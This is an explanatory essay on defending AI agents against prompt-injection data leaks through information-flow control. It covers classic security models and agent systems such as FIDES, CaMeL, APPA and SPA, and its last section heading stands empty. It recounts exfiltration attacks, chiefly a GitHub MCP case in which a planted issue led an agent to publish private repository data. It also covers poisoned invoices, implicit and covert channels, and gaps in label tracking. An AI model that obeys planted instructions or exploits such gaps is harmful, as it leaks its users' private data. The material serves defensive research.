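# Information-flow control, separation by classification level and provable redaction as defences against data leaks by AI agents

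## How does a hijacked AI agent leak data, and what is information-flow control?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which let it search the web, read a mailbox, open files or send messages on a user's behalf. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides instructions in an email or a web page and the agent follows them. A common aim is exfiltration, which means sending data to someone not entitled to it. Information-flow control is a family of defences in which ordinary code, outside the model, tracks where data came from and controls where that data, and anything derived from it, may go. Computer scientists, many of them working for the US military, developed the idea in the 1970s for programs they could not trust, and researchers are now applying it to agents.

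### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which most agents work. The program that runs the agent sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, for example the email tool with a certain recipient and message. This request is only text, and the surrounding program decides whether to run the tool. The program then adds the result to the conversation and sends the lengthened conversation back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next.

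This arrangement lets a defender check every action, since each one passes through ordinary code before it takes effect. It also creates the weakness, because the program flattens the conversation into a single string, where a web page fetched in the third step sits in the same text as the user's request. Markers show where each part came from, but they are also only text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers on these attacks and defences, and traces the problem to this shared memory. A conventional program receives different kinds of input through separate channels, whereas an agent keeps all of it in one place with the same privilege, so hostile text can imitate trusted text and pull the model's attention away from the developer's instructions.

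The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as the name box on a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data as data, but according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that the model only predicts the most likely next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text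 so far. The agency prefers the analogy of a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

### Three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a hijacked agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant meets all three because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail.

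An agent can meet the last condition without an email tool. It can pass data out by fetching a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because a web address can itself carry data. Willison lists published attacks on more than a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route out, which left the model as likely as before to follow instructions in a stranger's text. Closing the route also helps only where one vendor chooses all the tools, because a user who connects tools from several makers can recreate the three conditions without noticing.

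In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which one tool supplied all three. The tool was GitHub's connector, which lets agents work in a user's GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Programmers use GitHub to keep code in repositories, some public and some private, and anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue with hidden instructions on the public repository. The user asked the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, only to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone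 could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The agent used permissions that the user had given it, and the tools worked as intended, with no tampering. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. The application asked the user to approve each tool call by default, but many users switch to "always allow" and stop checking the calls.

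GitHub (2025) later began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks the theft of such secrets, but it would probably have missed most of the data taken in the demonstration, such as salaries, which do not look like access tokens. Invariant Labs suggested a blunter rule that lets an agent access only one repository per session. This rule applies regardless of what the text says and would have stopped the attack, but it would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories. The practical question is whether a more precise rule can stop the attack without blocking those tasks.

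### Assuming the model is already hijacked

The more obvious defence is to recognise the attack, by training the model to resist it or by filtering inputs and outputs. Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways and needs only one that works. In the GitHub demonstration, the model's safety training and many off-the-shelf detectors failed to stop a fairly simple injection. Published success rates may also overstate how well detectors work. Wang and colleagues found that tests of defences still rely mainly on hand-written attacks, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to find effective wording.

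Information-flow control is designed for the worst case. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published about a year after the GitHub demonstration, gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because the model makes a mistake or an attacker directs it. The designer works out the worst that a sequence of tool calls could do and writes code that blocks the harmful ones. This code doesn't need to recognise an injection. It also blocks harmful calls the model makes by mistake, and Costa and colleagues point out that a model that misreads its user can do the same damage as an attacker.

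Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The defence also fails if the checking code is wrong or someone has marked private data as public. These are serious assumptions, but engineers can inspect code and markings in advance, whereas they have no comparable way to inspect a model's reaction to every sentence a stranger might write.

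### Confinement, secrecy and trust

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers how to use a program without trusting it. A customer runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to keep it from passing the data to the service's owner. Lampson observed that a service that does its work badly leaves wrong answers as evidence, whereas one that leaks generally leaves no sign. The strictest remedy, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson judged that impractical and proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be confined or trusted.

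In the same year, two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation doing work for the US Air Force, published a mathematical model of security for classified data. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defined a compromise as access to information without the right clearance or without a need to know it. The Bell-LaPadula model, as it is now called, rests on two rules, which *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) restated. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's (no reading up), and it may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as its own (no writing down).

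The first rule is common sense. Sandhu explains the second with a story about three users. Tom has a secret file that Dick may read and Harry may not. Harry gives Dick an excellent text editor, which secretly copies whatever Dick opens into a file that Harry can read. Ordinary permissions do not prevent this, because the editor acts with Dick's rights. Under the second rule, an editor that can read secret files can write only to files marked secret or higher, so Harry, who has no clearance, cannot open the copy. If Harry had a secret clearance, the rule would not help Tom. The rule restricts programs rather than people, because an organisation trusts a cleared employee to write an unclassified letter without putting secrets in it, but a program may contain a hidden function that its user knows nothing about. An agent under prompt injection is much like Dick's editor, except that the hostile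 instructions arrive with the data while the agent is working.

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) applies the same approach to trust. It addresses sabotage, in which a program reads corrupted data and then damages something important. Under Biba's strict policy, which mirrors the secrecy rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy than itself. The report also describes a less strict variant, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers the program's own level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Biba disliked how this behaved in practice. A program could read one untrustworthy file and lose access to the objects it needed to finish its job, with no recovery short of a restart, and agents that read the open web face the same problem.

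### The lattice

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put these schemes into a common mathematical form in 1976. Every piece of data carries a label, a tag recording who may read it or how far its source is trusted. The model needs two operations on labels. The relation A → B means that information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. The combination A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from A and B together. If a program computes a value from inputs labelled A₁ to Aₙ, it may store the result in a place labelled B only when

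A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

Denning argued that the labels must form a lattice. In a lattice, any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. The operator ⊕ gives this label. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying from A to C by copying through B. Sandhu notes that this rule does not fit an organisation that wants secret data to reach the public only through a process that cleans it first.

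A small example needs only two secrecy labels, public and secret, and two trust labels, trusted and untrusted. Information may flow from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted, never the other way. Together they give four labels:

| Label of the data | Example | Where it may flow |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | The user's harmless request | Anywhere |
| Public, untrusted | An issue filed by a stranger | Untrusted places, public or secret |
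| Secret, trusted | The user's private repository | Secret places, trusted or untrusted |
| Secret, untrusted | Text based on both the issue and the repository | Only places that are both secret and untrusted |

Once the agent in the GitHub case had read both the issue and the private repository, the combined label of its context was secret and untrusted. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so information-flow control forbids the agent from sending data from that context there, however the planted issue was worded. Microsoft describes a policy that blocks the attack this way but still lets the agent work unattended on only public repositories or only private ones.

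### Flows and channels

Copying is only the most obvious way for information to move. Denning calls a flow explicit when a program transfers data, or something computed from it, directly to another place. Someone who reads a confidential letter aloud over the phone causes an explicit flow, and so does an agent that pastes a summary of the letter into an email.

An implicit flow carries information through whether an action happens. Denning's example is the line "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at some other value. Anyone who later reads b learns whether a was zero, even if the program never wrote to b. Similarly, if a clinic telephones only the patients with bad results, a patient who gets no call can infer that their results were fine. Denning therefore required that whatever a program writes inside a branch carry the label of the branch's condition as well as the labels of the data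 written. The Bell-LaPadula rules are cruder and treat everything written by a program cleared to read secrets as secret. This covers both explicit and implicit flows, but it also blocks a good deal of harmless output.

Data can also leak without passing through a file or message. Lampson used the name "covert channels" for paths never intended to carry information, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. A spy who moves a flowerpot to one side of a balcony to arrange a meeting is using a similar signal. In Sandhu's example, a program with access to secrets takes up a large share of the machine's memory, and an uncleared program asks for memory and notes whether it gets any, which conveys a little information each time. Sandhu put the capacity of such channels at up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to limit them. The timing of events, rather than the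 events themselves, can also carry the signal, as Shmatikov describes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

A side channel leaks information as a by-product of ordinary work, without anyone inside the system deliberately sending it. A burglar can infer from dark windows and a full letterbox that a family is on holiday. Similarly, an observer may learn something from the time a computer system takes to reply or the size of an encrypted message.

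Denning explicitly excluded covert channels from the lattice model, and Sandhu says lattice rules can't address them, leaving them to the engineers who build each system. Closing all of them would amount to noninterference, the guarantee that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Lampson thought it possible in principle to block them all, for instance by slowing a program down so that its running time reveals nothing, but he expected the cost to be high. For customers willing to tolerate some leakage, he suggested the cheaper option of limiting how much information the channels can carry.

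## How do labels on data decide what an agent may do?

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, applies the lattice rules inside the agent loop. The program that runs the agent labels every tool result, works out a label for whatever the model produces from those results, and checks the labels against a policy before it runs the next tool. The policy engine, which makes this check, returns the same result for the same labels, however persuasive the text that led the model to request the call.

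### Labels on tool results

A FIDES label records both the secrecy of data and its integrity, meaning whether it is trusted. In an office, a list of the people who may read the data is more useful than "public" or "secret". For example, an email from Priya to Alex has the readers {Alex, Priya}. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request are trusted and public by default.

Tools usually return structured data, so a label can cover a whole result or a single field. Labelling individual fields helps with a mailbox, because an attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't change some of the timestamps the mail system adds. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the attacks planted text in it.

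Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, point to sources of labels that many companies already have, such as mail servers that mark outside messages as external and document systems that record how sensitive a file is. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. This leaves out anyone who was forwarded the email, but the error is safe because it makes the label too strict rather than too loose. They also suggest that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it. Detectors can miss injections, however, and Costa and colleagues warn that relabelling could weaken the security guarantees.

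### How labels spread

FIDES combines labels by Denning's rule while the agent runs, a technique called taint tracking. The basic version keeps one label for the conversation so far, which each new message can only leave unchanged or make more restrictive, so one untrusted message makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES combines reader lists by intersection, because a person may read a text based on two documents only if they may read both.

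The model's output takes the label of the whole conversation, even if the model used a single sentence of it. Costa and colleagues accept this because they have no precise way to trace labels through a model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes that as an open problem. A tool's result then gets the label

label of the call ⊕ labels of the arguments ⊕ labels of the data the tool may read,

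where ⊕ is Denning's least upper bound. The arguments belong in the formula because a result can give them away. If an agent searches the company's files for a phrase from a confidential memo, the list of hits reveals something about the memo.

### The check before each call

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** a consequential tool call may run only if the label of the call and the labels of all its arguments are trusted.
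- **Permitted readers:** a tool may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. If R is the set of people on the channel and S the set of permitted readers, the rule is R ⊆ S.

The trusted-action policy stops prompt injection. The permitted-readers policy alone would still let a stranger's text trigger an email, but the email could carry data only to people already entitled to it. If only the trusted-action policy is enforced, the agent can send data to new readers as long as nothing untrusted could have prompted it to. Costa and colleagues assume that the user intended such a release. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised release of data to readers its label would exclude, and it is "robust" when an attacker cannot trigger it.

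Microsoft has published a sample policy of this kind for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program. If the conversation is trusted, the engine allows the message. Otherwise it fetches the channel's current members and allows the message only if all of them may read the text. If some may not, the engine tells the user who would gain access and asks whether to send the message. That specific question is easier to answer well than a routine request to approve a tool call.

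Microsoft also works through a case with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One comes from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another comes from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet entitled to see them. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco. The permitted readers of the draft are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

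Marco is not on the list, so the agent can't send the reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, its readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without his approval.

The engine makes this decision without reading the draft, so it is hard to fool but can't distinguish a harmless message from a leak. A reply to Marco about lunch would get the same label if the agent wrote it in the same conversation. So would a reply to Priya, who supplied the figures but is not in {Alex} either.

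### Why a plain agent gets stuck

Within a conversation, labels only tighten. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) calculate that a conversation's label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of possible readers and |T| is the number of trust levels. With ten readers and two trust levels, the limit is eleven, after which the agent has no permissions left to lose. They also show that an agent blocked because of too little trust or an unauthorised recipient can never clear the block by reading more. Biba saw the same problem in the low-water mark.

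A single untrusted item can be enough to block an action. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. The job takes two tool calls, and the request determines both. But when a plain agent reads the emails into its conversation, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks the Slack message even if the emails contain no attack. Any later task in the same conversation that involves a consequential action also fails.

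### Keeping data away from the planner

FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data from the planner. When part of a tool result would tighten the conversation's label, the program stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". The label stays with the stored text, and the conversation keeps its old label. The planner can then pass that name to the Slack tool as the message to send, and the program replaces it with the stored text just before the call runs.

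A policy can then set different requirements for different parts of a tool call. For example, it can require that the planner chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted conversation, but allow untrusted text in the message. The system still checks that the recipient is permitted to read that text. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested hid only untrusted data and relied on the policies to protect secret data.

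Variables are enough when the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains, but not for a summary, because a model has to read the emails. Willison proposed a solution in 2023 called the dual-model pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools.

In FIDES the quarantined model is itself a tool. The planner sends it a question and the names of some variables, and the program stores the answer in a new variable with the combined labels of all its inputs. To summarise three emails for a colleague, the planner fetches the emails, requests a summary and sends the resulting variable, without seeing any of the text. An injection can still spoil the summary, as in Costa and colleagues' example of an email that instructs the quarantined model to leave it empty. The pattern protects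 the choice of action, but an attacker can still manipulate the content unless the policy also requires trusted arguments.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the data. Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES handles this in five steps:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which go into variables.
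2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. It looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool without looking inside.

The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the restriction in the second step by ruling out every token that doesn't fit the required form, so the restriction holds even if the model follows an injected instruction. Such an instruction can still reverse the answer, but it can't turn it into a sentence. The planner can also offer a short list of choices, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

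The yes or no is still untrusted, because a stranger's email determined it. FIDES therefore adds the answer's type to the answer's label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no to a choice from a short list to free text. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted sentence, on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an injected instruction.

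This is an exception to the rules, and Costa and colleagues did not use it in their tests. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that such exceptions are hard to audit. On a given run, a reviewer can't tell whether an admitted value is the harmless release the designer intended or a leak that looks the same. The objection is stronger for secrets than for injected instructions, because a single bit can be the whole secret, such as whether a company will accept a takeover bid.

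CaMeL, another system from 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with generated code. As Garby and colleagues describe it, the privileged model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks labels through it. In their example, an injected instruction would make the program email an outsider only if an account balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the condition depends on secret data. FIDES does not track implicit flows like this one. Garby and colleagues also found paths that CaMeL's tracking misses.

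### Disposable branches

FIDES and CaMeL build the separation between two models into the agent's design. APPA, the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, lets an ordinary agent create a separation when it needs one. Before the agent reads something risky, it opens a branch, which is a temporary copy of the conversation. Whatever the agent reads there tightens only the branch's label, and the agent can discard the branch afterwards.

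A branch must start with its parent's label. If it started with a clean one, an agent that had already read a secret could evade the policy by opening a branch and sending the secret from there. If the agent abandons the branch, the parent's label doesn't change. If the branch returns ordinary text, the parent must accept the tighter label that comes with it. The parent can also set a format for the answer before the branch reads anything. The format may include yes/no values, numbers within limits, choices from a closed list and bounded collections of these, but not free text.

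In one example, a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. Reading the tracker directly would make the conversation untrusted and block the update. The agent instead opens a branch to read the tracker. The branch may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component name, so the text of the page stays inside it.

A hijacked branch could return a false value in the right form, for example by reporting a severe fault as minor. Even a choice from a closed list can carry a little secret information. Checking a value's form therefore doesn't make it trusted or public. The organisation that deploys the agent must decide whether to treat the value as either, and if it treats the value as neither, the parent's label tightens as usual. Throwing away a branch doesn't undo its actions in the outside world.

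APPA also fixes a timing problem. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one call. A policy engine that checks only the conversation's label before the call would allow it, because the conversation contains nothing secret yet. APPA adds the label of the data that the tool has declared it will read, and checks the combined label before the call. It then checks the actual result before the planner receives it, in case the declaration was wrong. When APPA blocks a call, it reports which permitted steps could clear the block. For example, a manager might approve a particular refund, which would allow only that exact call and leave the conversation's label unchanged.

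Garby and colleagues provide similar tools in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. One command copies the conversation for a single computation and then discards the copy. Another empties the conversation. The program, rather than the surrounding framework, determines where to isolate untrusted text. It can override an integrity label only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find.

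### Plans fixed in advance

An agent can also avoid contamination by finishing its plan before it reads anything. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) calls the planner once per request, and the planner writes a complete plan in a restricted language with six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching on a condition and repeating steps over a list. Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the plan using only labels. It redacts items that the user may not see, and rejects the whole plan if a step would break the policy in any other way.

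The plan sets out every branch in advance, so the checker can apply Denning's rule for implicit flows to all of them. The quarantined model's answers, even short ones, keep the labels of the text it read.

SPA never returns a rejected plan to the planner, because Girrens and Wang don't want the planner to keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. As a result, when a tool returns something unexpected, the agent can only follow branches it wrote beforehand.

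Girrens and Wang pay particular attention to agents that remember earlier work. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier named Acme, and an attacker has put the wrong bank account in it. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The attacker needs no injected instruction, because an agent that faithfully follows the request will pay the wrong account. SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of its contents. When the plan fetches the invoice, the label comes back with it, and if the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan. It would also reject a plan to pay a genuine invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that many legitimate tasks depend on outside data of this kind.

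Files that an agent writes can also carry secrets into later sessions. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that combines the labels of the conversation, the arguments and every input it observes a command reading. The shell keeps a label for each file after the command ends, so a later session can't treat a secret file as new. Each file has only one label, so a single secret line makes the whole file secret.

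### Finer labels, weaker guarantees

In the designs above, a model's output inherits every label in its context, so the designs limit what enters the context. Other researchers try to determine which inputs influenced the output. If the agent fetched ten documents and used only the trusted ones, treating the answer as untrusted seems needlessly strict.

Siddiqui and colleagues first let the model answer from all the documents. They then choose a less restrictive label L′, keep only the documents that it allows, and measure how well the model would still predict the same answer. They accept L′ if

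U(answer, all documents) − U(answer, documents allowed by L′) ≤ λ,

where U scores the prediction and λ is the loss they are willing to tolerate. The model then writes a new answer from the smaller set, and that answer gets the label L′. In one of their examples, an untrusted search result turns out to be unnecessary, and the agent can produce the same answer from trusted documents. The search can miss the best label, because adding a document sometimes makes a model's predictions worse.

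*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is meant to do this with less computation. It makes a single pass, whereas the researchers estimate that the earlier method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels. A screener picks the passages that matter for the next step. The program combines their labels, masks every passage whose label is more restrictive than the combined label, and lets the planner continue from what remains. If the next tool call would break the policy, the user has to confirm it. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

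Zhong and colleagues say that a mistake by the screener can't compromise security. If it wrongly dismisses a passage, the program masks the passage and the planner has less to work with, while wrongly including one makes the label stricter, so the user sees more requests for confirmation. This argument holds for direct copying, but the screener also reads the masked text, and its choice affects what the planner sees. Under Denning's rule for branches, the planner's output should carry the label of the text that influenced that choice. Siddiqui and colleagues' method has the same gap, since the answer from the full set of documents helps decide which smaller set the model may use. Both methods leave this indirect influence untracked to keep labels less restrictive.

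They also differ in how they treat unlabelled data. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving it the most restrictive label. RTBAS treats it as public and trusted, so a tool that someone forgot to label can be used to bypass the policy. APPA marks it as unknown and lets it pass until a check depends on the label. APPA then calls a conversion that the deployer registered in advance, or blocks the action if there is none.

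*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), a geometric method from Columbia University, gives up more than the other methods. It measures influence in bits instead of passing labels on whole. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. *GIF* makes small random changes to the numbers for one passage and calculates how much the model's next token would reveal about those changes. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. An estimated 82 bits flow from that instruction into the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the context.

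Computing the flow exactly is impractical for a large model, so they replace the model near the given prompt with a simpler channel whose capacity is

½ log det(I + τM).

τ is the size of the random changes, I is the identity matrix, and M measures how strongly a small change in each direction affects the model's predictions. The true flow provably never exceeds this figure by more than an error that shrinks faster than τ does.

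The guarantee therefore covers only very small changes around one fixed prompt. An attacker who rewrites a sentence or a user who replaces one secret with another makes a large change. A low score does not show that the output would stay the same if the secret were different, which a strict secrecy rule requires. The method also relies on a judge model, which sees the few most influential passages and decides whether to allow the action. Štorek and colleagues say that this doesn't replace a formal policy. It is better understood as a way to give a detector less to read, and the detector can still make mistakes.

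### Where labels are in use

The deployments so far use conservative labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the GitHub MCP server, the connector through which Invariant Labs had stolen private data. Users have to switch the feature on. The server then marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels are easy to apply, but a private repository can contain text from outside, such as a customer's bug report pasted in by an employee, which would wrongly be marked as trusted.

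Labels have no effect unless the program that runs the agent checks them. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for this, which users must enable. It updates the conversation's label after every tool result and attaches the label to the next call. It enforces policies only for selected tools from the GitHub MCP server. It does not yet support other MCP servers, so a mailbox or database connected through one of them gets no such protection.

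Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, implements more of the FIDES design. Its Python security module can store untrusted results in variables, query them through a quarantined model, and either block a forbidden call or ask the user about it. The developer has to turn the module on and specify which tools may run in an untrusted conversation.

Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds labels when the server supplies none. For each tool, someone must write a description of the structure of its results, a function that works out their labels, and a policy. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own office products. It also suggests a shortcut that uses the descriptions MCP tools can already carry. An engine could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, allow a tool that reads from the open web only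 when its arguments are public, and send destructive actions to the user for review. This saves most of the work, but it relies on the maker of each tool to describe it correctly. MCP has no agreed standard for labels or policies yet, and Microsoft plans to propose one to MCP's developers.

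## What has been proved about labelled agents, and what do the proofs leave out?

An error in the code that tracks labels can let a secret leak unnoticed. To rule out such errors, researchers build a mathematical model of the agent, define what counts as a leak, and prove that no run of the model contains one. The proof's value depends on the definition, and work on agents uses two. Explicit secrecy guarantees that the system never copies secret data, directly or after processing, to a public place. Noninterference is stricter and guarantees that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe.

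### Explicit secrecy

Programmers were using taint tracking before anyone had looked closely at what it guarantees. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) proposed explicit secrecy as that guarantee and proved that the core algorithms of several popular taint trackers satisfy it.

Costa and colleagues adapted the definition to agents. In their model, a datastore d is everything that tools can read or write, such as mailboxes, files and public channels. Each item is either secret or public, and an outsider sees every change to the public items. Two datastores look alike to the outsider, written d₁ ≈ d₂, if their public items are the same.

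An agent's tool calls change the datastore. Let g be the total change made by one particular run, treated as a recipe that could be applied to any datastore. If a run that starts from d₁ has the effect g, explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ ≈ d₁.

In other words, if someone repeated the same actions on a datastore with different secrets, the outsider would see no difference. A tool call that copies a salary file to a public web page fails this test, because it would publish different text if the salaries were different.

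Costa and colleagues state that the FIDES loop can enforce this property, provided the model always gives the same reply to the same input. They define the property in full but don't write out a proof.

The formula is also weaker than the description in words. In the FIDES model, the conversation belongs to the agent rather than to the datastore, and g keeps the arguments that the agent used. Suppose an agent reads a salary with one tool call and types it into a public message with the next. Repeating those actions on another datastore posts the same number, whatever salary that datastore holds, so the formula is satisfied even though the agent has copied a secret. FIDES would still block the message because the message inherits the salary's label, so its permitted-readers policy is stricter here than the formula it is supposed to enforce.

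### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Let F(d) be the datastore that results when the agent runs from d and makes its own decisions along the way. Noninterference requires that

F(d₁) ≈ F(d₂) whenever d₁ ≈ d₂.

The recipe g repeats decisions the agent has already made, whereas under F the agent decides again for each datastore. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales figure and posts "Thanks for a great quarter" in a public channel only if the figure is above 10 million.

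| Actions | If sales are 12 million | If sales are 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does at 12 million | Message posted | Message posted |
| What the agent does at 8 million | No message | No message |

Explicit secrecy requires the two results in each row to match. They do, so the agent satisfies it. Noninterference requires the actual result at 12 million (top left) to match the actual result at 8 million (bottom right), and the agent fails because these differ. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from the channel whether sales passed 10 million, although the message contains no figure.

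FIDES would probably block this message too, for the same reason as the salary message. The example shows only that explicit secrecy doesn't rule out such leaks. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer limited information from the agent's decisions.

They stopped at explicit secrecy because they consider noninterference too restrictive. In their view, once an agent had called any tool that may read a secret, noninterference would essentially forbid it to call any tool that may write somewhere public. They note that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, made the same compromise. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld write more generally that taint tracking is lightweight and good at finding bugs but gives little formal assurance, while full information-flow control gives formal guarantees but has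 had limited practical impact. They propose a range of methods in between.

Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest in programs that can easily turn data into decisions, because the decisions can then carry secrets efficiently. Agents that write and run their own code are such programs.

### Why testing cannot establish noninterference

The log of a single run shows that the agent posted a message, but not whether it would have posted the same message if the secret had been different. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, therefore classes noninterference as a property of sets of runs rather than individual runs.

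This limits what a benchmark can establish. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define a version of noninterference that allows for random replies and for information the agent may legitimately use. Let Bad be a forbidden outcome, such as revealing another customer's data. Let L(o) be the part of an outside text o that the policy allows the agent to use. For any text o that an attacker can produce, and any harmless text o₀ with L(o) = L(o₀), the definition requires

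|Pr(Bad given o) − Pr(Bad given o₀)| ≤ ε.

The definition allows an agent to summarise a document, but hidden instructions in the document must not change the probability of the forbidden outcome by more than ε. To test this, Alpay and Alpay plant marker strings in data that the agent should not reveal and look for them in its replies. A marker in a reply proves a leak, but finding none proves little, because the model may have paraphrased the secret and the definition also covers attacks that were not tested.

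A proof has to cover every pair of runs. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding technique reduces this to two conditions on single steps. First, if two states look alike to the outsider, taking a step from each must lead to states that still look alike. Second, a step that involves only secrets must leave the outsider's view unchanged. Together these conditions imply that two runs of any length that start out looking alike will also end looking alike.

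Barthe lists many conventional systems for which researchers have produced computer-checked proofs of such properties. For one of them, the operating-system kernel seL4, they proved a variant in which information can cross between parts of the system only through specified channels. Agents are harder to analyse because a language model's replies are random and may contain code for the agent to run.

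### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for agents of this kind in 2026. Their language, LLMbda, builds on the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions. An LLMbda program can add a message to its conversation with a model and ask for a reply. If the reply is code, the program runs it. The program can also fork (temporarily copy) or clear the conversation.

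Every value carries a label, and the conversation carries the combined label of everything sent to it. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which it needs to apply Denning's rule for branches. In the sales example, everything inside the branch "if sales are above 10 million", including the command to post a fixed sentence, would run under the secret label.

Code written by the model runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If a hidden instruction in a stranger's email leads the model to write hostile code, every result of that code is labelled untrusted, and also secret if the conversation contained a secret. The theorem therefore holds whatever the model writes and however the interpreter reads it. It applies to every program in the language, whereas the FIDES result applies to one agent loop.

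Tools check labels before they act, and if a check fails, the program stops.

### What "termination-insensitive" permits

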